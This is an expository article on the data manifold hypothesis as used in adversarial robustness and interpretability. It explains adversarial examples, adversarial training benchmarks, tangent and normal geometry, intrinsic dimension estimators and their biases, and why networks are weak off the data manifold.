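# Data manifold assumptions in adversarial robustness and neural network interpretability

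## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and manifolds

The data manifold assumption is the hypothesis that real data fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. For example, a neural network that classifies small colour photographs accepts any grid of pixel values, but nearly all such grids look like static. Researchers in adversarial robustness, who study how models respond to small changes chosen to mislead them, use the assumption to explain why such changes work. Researchers in interpretability, who study how networks reach their outputs, use it to judge explanations and to describe a network's internal states.

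### Images as points, classifiers as regions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, these numbers are the coordinates of one point in a space with 3,072 axes. The number of axes is called the ambient dimension, D.

A classifier is a function f that gives every point of this space a label, dividing the space into regions. Most classifiers compute a continuous score and then apply a threshold. With two classes, f might return "cat" wherever the score g(x) is positive and "dog" wherever it is negative. The points where g(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. With ten classes, a network computes ten scores and returns the class with the highest score, so the boundary consists of the points where the top two scores tie.

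The input gradient of a score at x is the vector of its D partial derivatives, one for each pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the score changes as that pixel value rises, and the vector points in the direction of steepest increase. For a linear score g(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere, but for a neural network it differs from image to image. At a point on the decision boundary, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives an obvious direction for crossing it.

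Calling a change δ "small" requires a measure of its size. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, point out that L2 stays small when many pixels change a little and grows when a few change a lot, while L-infinity sets no limit on how many pixels change. The most common limit for 32 by 32 images is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, or eight steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by this maximum gives an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, about 1.74. The usual L2 limit for the same images is 0.5, which is only 2.3 brightness steps per coordinate if spread evenly.

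### The discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a set size limit, so that a model misclassifies it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name. Given an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l and x + r was still a valid image. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with an optimiser. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label photographs it had classified correctly as "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two brightness steps.

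Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. The network fails near these images in particular directions that random noise seldom hits. Examples built against one MNIST model also caused errors on others, at rates between 2% and 87.1% depending on the pair. Changes of about the same size were enough to make linear classifiers and deep networks fail.

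Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper put online in 2017, approached the problem from computer security. They wanted to get malicious PDF files past a detector. Their attack starts from a malicious file and follows the gradient of the detector's score downhill, stopping at a maximum distance from the original. They noticed that the descent could enter regions with almost no data, where training barely constrains the score. This was a problem for an attacker with only an imperfect copy of the detector, since the real detector might behave differently there. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulled the attack towards regions where legitimate files are common.

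Attacks on classifiers predate both groups' work. Serban and colleagues trace them back to 2004, when Dalvi and others fooled linear spam filters by editing e-mails. The 2013 results were surprising because the changes were so small.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The standard defence is adversarial training: train the model on adversarial examples that carry their correct labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a problem with two nested parts:

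min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the true label of x, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which training software approximates by taking small steps along the sign of the loss gradient with respect to the input. After each step, it clips any pixel change larger than 8/255 back to that limit. Training typically uses ten steps per image, which makes each iteration take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

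Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the size limit. It can only fall as attacks improve, and many published defences have proved less robust than first reported. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, introduced a public leaderboard to make evaluations more reliable. It scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers the score if anyone finds a stronger one. The leaderboard normally excludes defences that use randomness, lack usable gradients or run an optimisation loop on each input, because these often hinder the attack without making the model much more robust.

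The most-used track is CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes, with the L-infinity limit of 8/255. These are some of the entries on RobustBench:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (Madry and colleagues, 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

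The record dates from 2024, and the leaderboard appears not to have changed since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same model in first place, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found 98 models on the track, none published after 2024. Bunzel gives a higher top figure, 75.28%, for a different model, but that is its score under AutoAttack alone, and a stronger attack has since lowered it to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

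So the best model errs on about 26% of attacked images, and the attack causes about 20 percentage points of that. Some of these may not be real errors. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from this small study that about a tenth of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. One image of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. When they extrapolated from models of many sizes, accuracy on attacked images levelled off near 90%, which roughly matches that estimate. An L-infinity limit is therefore only a rough way to ensure that a change preserves an image's content, and at 8/255 on tiny images it sometimes fails.

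### Manifolds and their tangent and normal directions

A manifold is a smooth shape that looks flat from close up. The simplest case is a curve drawn on a page. The page has two dimensions, but one number fixes a position on the curve. Similarly, two numbers fix a position on a sheet of paper hanging in a three-dimensional room, however the sheet bends. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) define a manifold's intrinsic dimension k as the number of coordinates needed to describe it around each of its points.

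A manifold's codimension is D − k, the dimension of the surrounding space minus the dimension of the manifold. The curve on the page and the sheet in the room both have codimension 1, and a thread in the room has codimension 2. If the photographs in CIFAR-10 lay on a manifold of dimension 30, a figure chosen only for illustration, its codimension would be 3,042.

The tangent space at a point on a manifold contains the directions that run along the manifold there. It is a line for the curve and a plane for the sheet. The normal space contains the directions perpendicular to the tangent space. For the sheet, this is a single line sticking out of the paper. For a k-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional input space, the tangent space has k dimensions and the normal space has the remaining D − k, so any small change to an input splits uniquely into a tangent part and a normal part.

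Suppose the sheet is level at some point, and a perturbation δ moves that point by (3, 4, 12) millimetres, where the last coordinate points up. The tangent part of δ is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and the normal part is (0, 0, 12), which has length 12. The whole step has length √(25 + 144) = 13. Where the manifold is tilted, let U be the matrix whose columns are k tangent vectors of unit length at right angles to one another. The tangent part is then UUᵀδ, and the normal part is δ − UUᵀδ.

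On a curved manifold, a tangent step only approximates an on-manifold perturbation, which keeps the input on the manifold. If the sheet is rolled into a tube with a radius of 100 millimetres, a straight tangent step of 5 millimetres in the direction the paper curves ends about 0.12 millimetres off the paper, while a step of 50 millimetres ends almost 12 millimetres off it. How well the tangent space approximates the manifold thus depends on the curvature and the size of the step.

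The split also fits L2 better than L-infinity, because a perturbation can stay within an L-infinity limit while its tangent part exceeds it. For example, suppose a perturbation changes two pixels by 1 unit each, and the only tangent direction is (0.8, 0.6). The tangent part is (1.12, 0.84), which changes the first pixel by more than 1 unit.

*DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, applies the distinction between normal and tangent directions to photo edits. It treats pixelation and strong blur as mostly normal to the data manifold, and edits mild enough to preserve the statistics of natural images as mostly tangent to it.

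Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give each class its own manifold and call the union of these the data manifold. They assume that training images come only from the data manifold. Around each class manifold they draw a tube containing every point within a distance ε of it. An adversarial example is a point in one class's tube that the classifier assigns to another class, and a robust classifier labels every point in every tube correctly. Each tube has the full dimension D of the input space, even when the manifold inside it has fewer dimensions.

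It is tempting to check a classifier against tangent changes, then against normal ones, and to call it safe if it passes both tests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, built a counterexample. Their data manifold is a line segment of length 1 in a plane, and all its points have the same label. The decision boundary runs at a height of 1 above and below the segment, except over n narrow strips, each 1/n² wide, where it dips to a height of ε/2. Take ε = 0.2 and n = 10:

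- Moves along the segment never reach the boundary.
- Moves straight up or down reach it only from the strips, which cover a tenth of the segment.
- A slanting move of about 0.13 reaches it from anywhere, because no point is more than 0.082 from a strip.

The classifier can therefore be fooled at every point, even as n grows and the share of points vulnerable to a purely normal attack shrinks towards zero. Zhang and colleagues also proved a more reassuring result for small ε. If the share vulnerable to normal attacks is exactly zero, then ordinary errors and on-manifold attacks of size up to 2ε account for all the remaining risk.

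### Activations and interpretability

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, called its activations. A layer with 4,096 units turns every image into a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so the vocabulary of manifolds also applies to activations.

Interpretability researchers try to determine which parts of an input drove a model's decision and what its activations represent. Many methods for the first task blank out or blur parts of the input and record how the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that these altered inputs typically lie far from the data manifold, where the model is extrapolating.

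Early attempts to interpret activations often took one unit, collected the images that excited it most and looked for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this for single units of an MNIST network and found, for example, one that responded to a round stroke at the bottom of a digit. They then repeated it with random directions in the activation space, each a mixture of all the units, and the images looked just as coherent. They concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole more than in individual units. They judged the images by eye, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but later work has largely followed them in looking beyond single units, to directions and curves in activation space, often using sparse autoencoders.

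If every activation rises by 10%, the point moves directly away from the origin. It may well leave the manifold, even though the pattern of activity is the same, only stronger. *Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement* (2026) therefore removes this "gain" from the normal part of the displacement and counts only the remainder as off-manifold. This separation fails where the outward direction is tangent to the manifold, as on a cone with its tip at the origin.

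One can study the shape of three objects. The set of real inputs has an unknown dimension k, presumably far below the dimension D of the input space. The decision boundary lies in the same space and has dimension D − 1 wherever the gradient of the score is not zero. The set of activations that real inputs produce lies in a different space for each layer, with its own ambient and intrinsic dimensions.

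## What the manifold hypothesis claims and how dimension is measured

The manifold hypothesis claims that real data have few dimensions and that they form a manifold. Neither claim implies the other. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (Jones and Lanners, 2026) gives an example of each property without the other. Three lines that meet at a point, like the letter Y, have one dimension but are not a manifold, because they do not look like a single line near the meeting point. A 999,999-dimensional sphere in a space of a million dimensions is a manifold but is not low-dimensional. Jones and Lanners accept the first claim but reject the second for most real data, which they think branch and change dimension from place to place. Work on adversarial examples often needs both claims, since a set has well-defined tangent and normal spaces only where it is a manifold.

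### Versions of the hypothesis

In the strictest version, every real input lies exactly on one smooth manifold, with the same dimension k everywhere. "Smooth" usually means the manifold has no creases and its curvature stays finite. It could still bend very sharply, or fold back until it almost touches itself, so many proofs also assume a minimum reach. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) defines the reach τ as the largest distance such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A circle with a radius of 100 millimetres has a reach of 100 millimetres, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. Two flat, parallel sheets 10 millimetres apart have a reach of only 5 millimetres, because a point midway between them has a nearest point on each.

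Reach τ also limits how quickly a manifold curves away from its tangent space. Fefferman and colleagues quote a theorem of Federer's that a point of the manifold at distance s from x lies at most s²/(2τ) from the tangent space at x. The tangent approximation is therefore good for steps that are short compared with the reach. Proofs usually assume that the inputs are drawn independently from a density that is positive over the whole manifold, so that a large enough sample leaves no part of it empty.

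Cameras add noise, so a more realistic version of the hypothesis places the data near the manifold. Each input is then a point on the manifold plus a small random change to all D coordinates. The manifold still has to be smooth, and the noise has to be small compared with the manifold's reach, or we cannot tell which part of the manifold an input came from. Noise that is small in each pixel can still move the whole image a long way. If every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image has noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level, the image moves about √3,072 ≈ 55 levels in the L2 norm. On the 0 to 1 scale this is 0.22, over two-fifths of the usual L2 limit for attacks, and almost all of the movement is normal to the manifold.

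Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, object to assigning all images a single dimension, because a handwritten 8 need not vary in as many ways as a handwritten 1. They propose that images lie on a union of separate manifolds, each with its own dimension. Allowing the dimensions to differ is new, because separate pieces of equal dimension already count as one manifold in mathematics. Each piece can have its own smoothness and reach, but the reach of the whole union is at most half the smallest gap between two pieces. The sample must also cover every piece. The class manifolds of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell fit this version of the hypothesis.

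The loosest version of the hypothesis uses a stratified space, which *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (Martinez, Tang and Lin, 2026) defines as a union of manifolds, or strata, that may have different dimensions and may intersect. Where two lines cross, some points arbitrarily close to the crossing have two nearest points, one on each line. The reach of the whole set is therefore zero, and theorems that need a positive reach no longer apply. The crossing itself has no single tangent space, so a perturbation there can't be split into a tangent part and a normal part.

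Martinez and colleagues replace the missing reach with several weaker assumptions:

- Each stratum is smooth and has a positive reach when taken alone.
- Strata cross at an angle instead of touching along a shared direction, so they move apart in proportion to the distance from the crossing.
- The crossing has a lower dimension than either stratum, so a random sample almost never falls exactly on it.
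- Every stratum supplies a fixed share of the data, with a density on it that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere.
- Any noise is Gaussian and equally strong on all strata.

### Tests of the hypothesis

A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so without further limits every dataset lies on a one-dimensional manifold. The hypothesis becomes testable only with a limit on how large and how sharply bent the manifold may be. Fefferman and colleagues fix a dimension k, a maximum volume V and a minimum reach τ. Their algorithm draws independent samples from an unknown distribution in a ball of radius 1 and returns one of two verdicts:

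1. There is a k-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C whose mean squared distance from the data is at most Cε.
2. There is no k-dimensional manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ whose mean squared distance from the data is at most ε/C.

Here ε is the tolerated error and C is a constant that depends only on k. For borderline data both statements can be true, in which case either verdict is correct. The algorithm returns a false verdict with probability at most δ, which the user chooses.

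The number of samples it needs does not depend on the ambient dimension D. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is N/ε², where

N = V · [ 1/τ^k + 1/(ετ)^(k/2) ].

The first term, V/τ^k, is roughly the number of patches of width τ needed to cover the manifold. With V = 1 and τ = 0.1, this is 100 for a surface and 10²⁰ for a 20-dimensional manifold. The bound on the running time is worse, since it grows exponentially with the number of samples. The theorem shows that the hypothesis is testable in principle, but the algorithm is impractical at the dimensions researchers report for photographs. Very small images are easier. Fefferman and colleagues cite a study in which 3 by 3 pixel images, treated as points in a nine-dimensional space, lay approximately on a Klein bottle, which is a two-dimensional surface.

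Practical tests of the manifold hypothesis use simplified methods. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) describes a test that fits flat pieces to the data at several scales. A different test rejected the smooth version of the hypothesis for token embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent pieces of words, but *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) cautions that a rejection does not show what kind of irregularity is present.

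Brown and colleagues tested whether images lie on a union of manifolds. Some image generators feed a random vector through a continuous function, so their outputs form one connected set. If real images lie on separate pieces, a single generator of this kind must also produce images in the gaps between them. The researchers therefore compared one generator trained on each whole dataset with separate generators trained on each class, using the same total computing budget. As a control, they also split the data at random instead of by class. They scored the results by FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

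| Dataset | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Three datasets show the expected pattern. On SVHN, the random split did best, though the first two scores have standard errors above 12. On CIFAR-100, the split by class did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images per class. When they split CIFAR-100 into clusters instead, the score improved to 134.3.

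The evidence for gaps is indirect. A generator would also perform poorly if only a few rare, ambiguous images connected the classes, so the test cannot distinguish fully separate classes from nearly separate ones. Brown and colleagues also estimated a dimension for each class. The estimates varied widely between classes on every dataset except SVHN, regardless of how many neighbours the calculation used.

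### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Most estimators rely on how quickly the number of samples within a distance r of a point grows with r. On a k-dimensional manifold, this number is proportional to r^k when r is small. Doubling r therefore multiplies it by four on a surface and by about a million on a 20-dimensional manifold. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) uses the pointwise dimension, which is this exponent in the limit of very small r. Because the pointwise dimension is defined at each point, it also applies to a union of manifolds, where it can differ from one manifold to another.

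Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, found a way to extract k from only two distances per sample. Let r₁ be the distance from a sample to its nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to its second nearest. Assume that the density of the data is constant out to r₂ and that the manifold is nearly flat over that distance. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the k-dimensional ball of radius r₂. The ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds some number r ≥ 1 exactly when the nearest neighbour falls inside the smaller ball of radius r₂/r. The probability of this is the ratio of the two volumes:

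P(r₂/r₁ > r) = (r₂/r)^k / r₂^k = r^(−k).

The density has dropped out. Writing r as e^t turns the formula into

P(log(r₂/r₁) > t) = e^(−kt),

which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/k. To estimate k, one computes log(r₂/r₁) for every sample, takes the average and inverts it:

k ≈ 1 / mean of log(r₂/r₁).

A mean of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20. In high dimensions, the method has to detect very small differences, because the median ratio is 2^(1/k), which falls from 1.41 for k = 2 to 1.035 for k = 20 and 1.007 for k = 100.

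Facco and colleagues use a slightly different method, fitting a straight line to the distribution of the log ratios. They leave out the largest tenth because a few outliers can badly distort the estimate. On 2,500 samples from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values, the estimate was 6.05 with the outliers and 22.16 without them. On a "Swiss roll", a sheet rolled up into a spiral, the estimate was 2.01 either way.

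Levina and Bickel's older method, published in 2004, averages log ratios over more neighbours, often between 3 and 20. The two-neighbour estimate is a special case of it, as Schulte and Rügamer point out. Using more neighbours makes the result less erratic but requires the density to be constant over a larger region.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio measures how evenly a dataset's variance is spread over directions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use it alongside the two-neighbour estimate to compare sets of natural images with the regions that a model assigns to each class. Let λ₁, …, λ_D be the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal axes. Then

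PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If n of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, PR is n. If one variance is much larger than all the others, PR is close to 1.

The two measures differ even for a circle. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, which the two-neighbour method finds given enough samples. But a circle of radius 1 has a variance of ½ along each of two axes, so its participation ratio is (½ + ½)² / (¼ + ¼) = 2.

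A winding curve can make the gap as large as one likes. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, used the curve

t ↦ (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t)

in a space of 100 dimensions. Over a full period, each coordinate has a variance of ½ and no two coordinates are correlated, so the participation ratio is (100 × ½)² / (100 × ¼) = 100. The intrinsic dimension is still 1. A method based on variances, which Stanczuk and colleagues ran for comparison, returned 98. With only a few dozen samples, distances between neighbours would not reveal the curve either, because the next sample along it would be about as far away as any other.

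The participation ratio can also underestimate intrinsic dimension. A 20-dimensional Gaussian cloud with a variance of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along each of the other 19 has an intrinsic dimension of 20, but its participation ratio is 11.9² / 100.19, or about 1.4. The gap is smaller for natural images. For the classes of CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues found a participation ratio of about 10 and a two-neighbour estimate of about 20. The images therefore vary in more directions than the participation ratio indicates, because a few directions account for much of the variance.

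### Measured dimensions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) reported the standard figures in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They applied the Levina–Bickel method to whole datasets, with 3 to 20 neighbours. Their estimates for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each in their experiments, were no higher than 43 dimensions.

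Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, estimated the dimension of two classes from each of the same three datasets. They compared the two-neighbour method with four variants of a calibrated method called DANCo. For each candidate dimension, DANCo simulates as many random points as the dataset has, then picks the candidate whose neighbour distances and angles best match the data. A shortage of samples distorts the simulated and real points in a similar way, so much of the error cancels. On 24 artificial manifolds of known dimension, the original DANCo was off by 6.3% on average and the two-neighbour method by 11.1%.

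| Dataset | Levina–Bickel, whole dataset (2021) | Two neighbours, single classes (2026) | Calibrated variants, single classes (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7–13 | 12–15 | 14–20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13–26 | 26 | 16–34 |
| ImageNet | 26–43 | 31–36 | 21–59 |

Differences in contrast partly explain the wide ranges in the last column. A high-contrast image lies farther from the average image than a low-contrast one, and this changes the angles between neighbours. In a simulation with 70 true dimensions and realistic differences in contrast, the original DANCo returned 22.8, and a variant that ignores the average angle returned 66.7. For ImageNet's koala photographs, the two versions returned 24.9 and 45.0. After Huang and colleagues gave every photograph the same contrast, they returned 72.2 and 70.0, so this routine preprocessing step almost tripled the original DANCo's estimate.

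The choice of estimator matters as much. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran eight estimators on 6,742 images of the digit 1 and got dimensions from 7.9 to 84.7. On 698 pictures of a sculpted face, the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7, though people generally take the dimension to be 3, with two for the camera's position and one for the lighting.

The highest dimension estimates for MNIST come from diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images. When the noise is slight, the network's correction points almost straight back to the manifold, so it lies in the normal space. Stanczuk and colleagues make many slightly noisy copies of an image, collect the corrections and count how many independent directions they span. This count estimates the codimension, and subtracting it from D gives an estimate of k. They obtained 11 and 51 for spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions in a 100-dimensional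 space, and 1 for the winding curve.

*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the method gives 66 dimensions for the MNIST digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and concludes that the figures of Pope and colleagues are severe underestimates. That may be right, but nobody knows the true dimension of MNIST, and the diffusion estimates depend on how well the network has learned the data and on a noise level small enough for the manifold to look flat. The theory behind such estimators is also still being developed. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) note in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* that the original proof for FLIPD, a related estimator, covered only flat manifolds.

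The disagreement does not affect arguments that need only a large codimension, as long as the data lie near a manifold at all. If CIFAR-10 had 200 intrinsic dimensions, far more than any estimate in the table, its codimension would still be 2,872. The disagreement matters more for arguments in which a quantity grows exponentially with k, because going from 13 to 70 dimensions then changes that quantity enormously.

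### Too few samples

Neighbour-based estimators tend to underestimate the intrinsic dimension k unless the number of samples grows exponentially with k. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If those images evenly filled a 20-dimensional ball, the nearest neighbour of an image at the centre would typically be almost two-thirds of the way to the edge. Reducing that distance to a tenth of the radius would take about 10²⁰ images.

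With neighbours this far away, the assumption of constant density fails. The ball around a typical image extends past the edge of the data, so the number of samples grows more slowly with distance than r^k. The second neighbour then lies farther out relative to the first, which lowers the estimate. Schulte and Rügamer show that the shortfall increases sharply with the true dimension. They also argue that estimates for a network's hidden layers do not even track changes in dimension from layer to layer.

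Pope and colleagues ran a revealing check on images of roughly known dimension. BigGAN, an image generator, turns 128 numbers into a photograph. By fixing most of these numbers and varying the rest at random, they could set an upper limit on the dimension of the resulting images. These are their estimates for 10,000 generated pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, with 20 neighbours:

| Numbers varied | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
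|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

The estimate stops rising at about 32. Part of the reason could be that the generator makes little use of some of its 128 inputs, so the true dimension may be below 128. But when Pope and colleagues added random noise in 2,560 independent directions to CIFAR-10, which made the true dimension at least 2,560, the estimates were between 136 and 197. The ImageNet estimate of 43 uses many more images than the basenji test, which should somewhat raise the highest dimension the method can detect. It is still safer to treat 43 as a lower bound, as Salvatore and colleagues do with their own two-neighbour estimates.

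### Noise and scale

Noise instead raises the estimated dimension. Facco and colleagues sampled 50,000 points from a flat plane and added very slight noise in 20 other directions. With subsets of about 1,000 points, the two-neighbour estimate was 2. In larger subsets, neighbours were closer together. Once the distances between them were comparable to the noise, the estimate rose, because at that scale the data do spread in all directions.

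They therefore recommend computing the estimate on subsets of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant. For handwritten 2s from MNIST, the estimate levelled off at 13.4 dimensions between 300 and 500 images. Using all 1,032 images would have given a higher figure, which they attribute to noise. This makes it harder to treat estimates as lower bounds on the manifold's dimension. Having too few samples lowers an estimate relative to the dimension of the noisy data, but that dimension can be far higher than the manifold's.

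Another remedy is to compare more distant neighbours. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, generalised the two-neighbour formula to the ratio of the distances to any two neighbours. Choosing farther neighbours makes the estimate less sensitive to noise and shows how the dimension changes with scale. Huang and colleagues built this ratio into DANCo and tested it on their 24 artificial manifolds, with noise equal to 40% of the typical distance between neighbours. The average error fell from 27.7% with the original DANCo to 17.6%.

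Digital images have whole-number brightness values, so at the finest scale a dataset of them consists of isolated points and has dimension zero. Taking the limit of ever smaller distances therefore doesn't give a useful dimension. A reported dimension describes the data at roughly the distance between neighbouring samples, which may differ from the size of an adversarial change.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, measured dimension separately for each image. They trained a network to estimate the probability density of 64 by 64 ImageNet images, then examined that density at different distances from individual images. Around some images, the density spread out in every direction over a neighbourhood of appreciable size. Around others, it had fewer dimensions even at distances smaller than one brightness step. The learned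 density may differ from the true one, but networks trained on non-overlapping data assigned nearly identical probabilities to each image, and such networks would have little reason to share the same mistakes. If the result holds, no single dimension k describes ImageNet, and some images have no low-dimensional manifold nearby at the scales examined.

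## Why networks are weak in directions off the data manifold

If the data manifold of CIFAR-10 has 30 dimensions, about 99% of the squared length of a random perturbation is normal to the manifold, and the network was trained on no examples in those directions.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that high codimension is a key source of adversarial examples, because a network can classify every point on the manifold correctly and still misclassify many points just off it. But high codimension alone does not make a network weak, since a classifier that ignored the directions normal to the manifold would be immune to changes in them. A full explanation must also include why ordinary training doesn't find such a classifier.

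### The decision axis

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the decision axis as the set of points that are equally close to two or more class manifolds and no closer to any other. Ideally, training would find this boundary. If two classes lie on parallel sheets 2 units apart, the axis is the plane midway between them. Let r be the shortest distance from the data manifold to the axis, which is 1 for the sheets. A classifier with the axis as its boundary correctly labels the tube of radius ε around each class manifold as long as ε < r. No classifier can do so for ε > r, because the tubes of two classes then overlap.

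The axis depends on the norm, so in general no single boundary is best against both L2 and L-infinity attacks. For either norm, a robust classifier exists whenever there is a gap between the classes, but learning one from a finite sample is difficult.

### How much of the tube adversarial training covers

Adversarial training teaches a network the correct label throughout a small ball around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared the volume of these balls with the volume of the tube around the data manifold, using the L2 norm. Here V_j denotes the volume of a ball of radius 1 in j dimensions, and the manifold is assumed to be flat, with k-dimensional volume A.

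1. A ball of radius ε has volume V_D ε^D, so the balls around n samples fill at most n V_D ε^D, and less if they overlap.
2. Each point of the manifold has a ball of normal directions around it, which has D − k dimensions and volume V_(D−k) ε^(D−k). The tube therefore has a volume of at least A V_(D−k) ε^(D−k).
3. Dividing the first volume by the second gives

covered share ≤ (V_D / V_(D−k)) · (n ε^k / A).

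The first factor depends only on the dimensions, and for a fixed k it shrinks towards zero as D grows. The second factor measures how densely the samples cover the manifold and does not involve D. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state the same bound for curved manifolds, provided ε is no larger than the reach.

For k = 2, suppose the manifold is a square with sides of length L and the samples lie on a grid with spacing √2 ε. The centre of each grid cell is then exactly ε from the nearest samples, so the balls just cover the square. This takes about L²/(2ε²) samples, which makes the second factor ½. The first factor, V_D / V_(D−2), equals 2π/D. The balls therefore cover at most π/D of the tube, which is 3.1% at D = 100 and 0.1% at D = 3,072. A classifier that is correct in every ball makes no mistakes on the square, but at D = 3,072 this guarantees nothing about the other 99.9% of the tube. With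 k = 20 and D = 3,072, the same kind of grid covers at most about 10⁻²⁰ of the tube.

The coverage is so low because most of a high-dimensional tube's volume is near its outer edge. With k = 2 and D = 100, half of the volume is more than 0.993ε from the square. A point that far out is inside a ball only if the nearest point on the square is within 0.12ε of a sample.

Adding samples helps only slowly. At D = 3,072, just matching the tube's volume would take about 980 times as many balls as covering the square. Even then, some of the tube would remain uncovered, because a point at height ε above a spot between samples is more than ε from every sample. Finitely many balls can cover the whole tube only if their radius is larger than the tube's.

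### Ball-based training and nearest neighbours

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore also consider balls of radius r, the largest radius at which the balls cannot conflict. They compare a learner that is correct inside these balls with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training sample.

Suppose two flat, k-dimensional sheets are 2 units apart, so that r = 1. If a point is at height ε above one sheet, towards the other, and the nearest sample is a distance δ away along the sheet, then the straight-line distance from the point to that sample is √(ε² + δ²).

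- The ball-based learner is certain to be right if this distance is at most 1, so it needs δ ≤ √(1 − ε²).
- Samples of the other class are at least 2 − ε away. The nearest-neighbour classifier is right if its own class has a closer sample, so it needs δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε).

Nearest neighbour can thus work with gaps 2/√(1 + ε) times as wide. The number of samples needed to cover a k-dimensional sheet is proportional to 1/δ^k, so the ball-based learner needs (2/√(1 + ε))^k times as many samples as nearest neighbour. This ratio is at least 2^(k/2), because ε is less than 1. For k = 20 it is at least 1,024, and it approaches a million when ε is small. The ratio grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension k and doesn't depend on the codimension.

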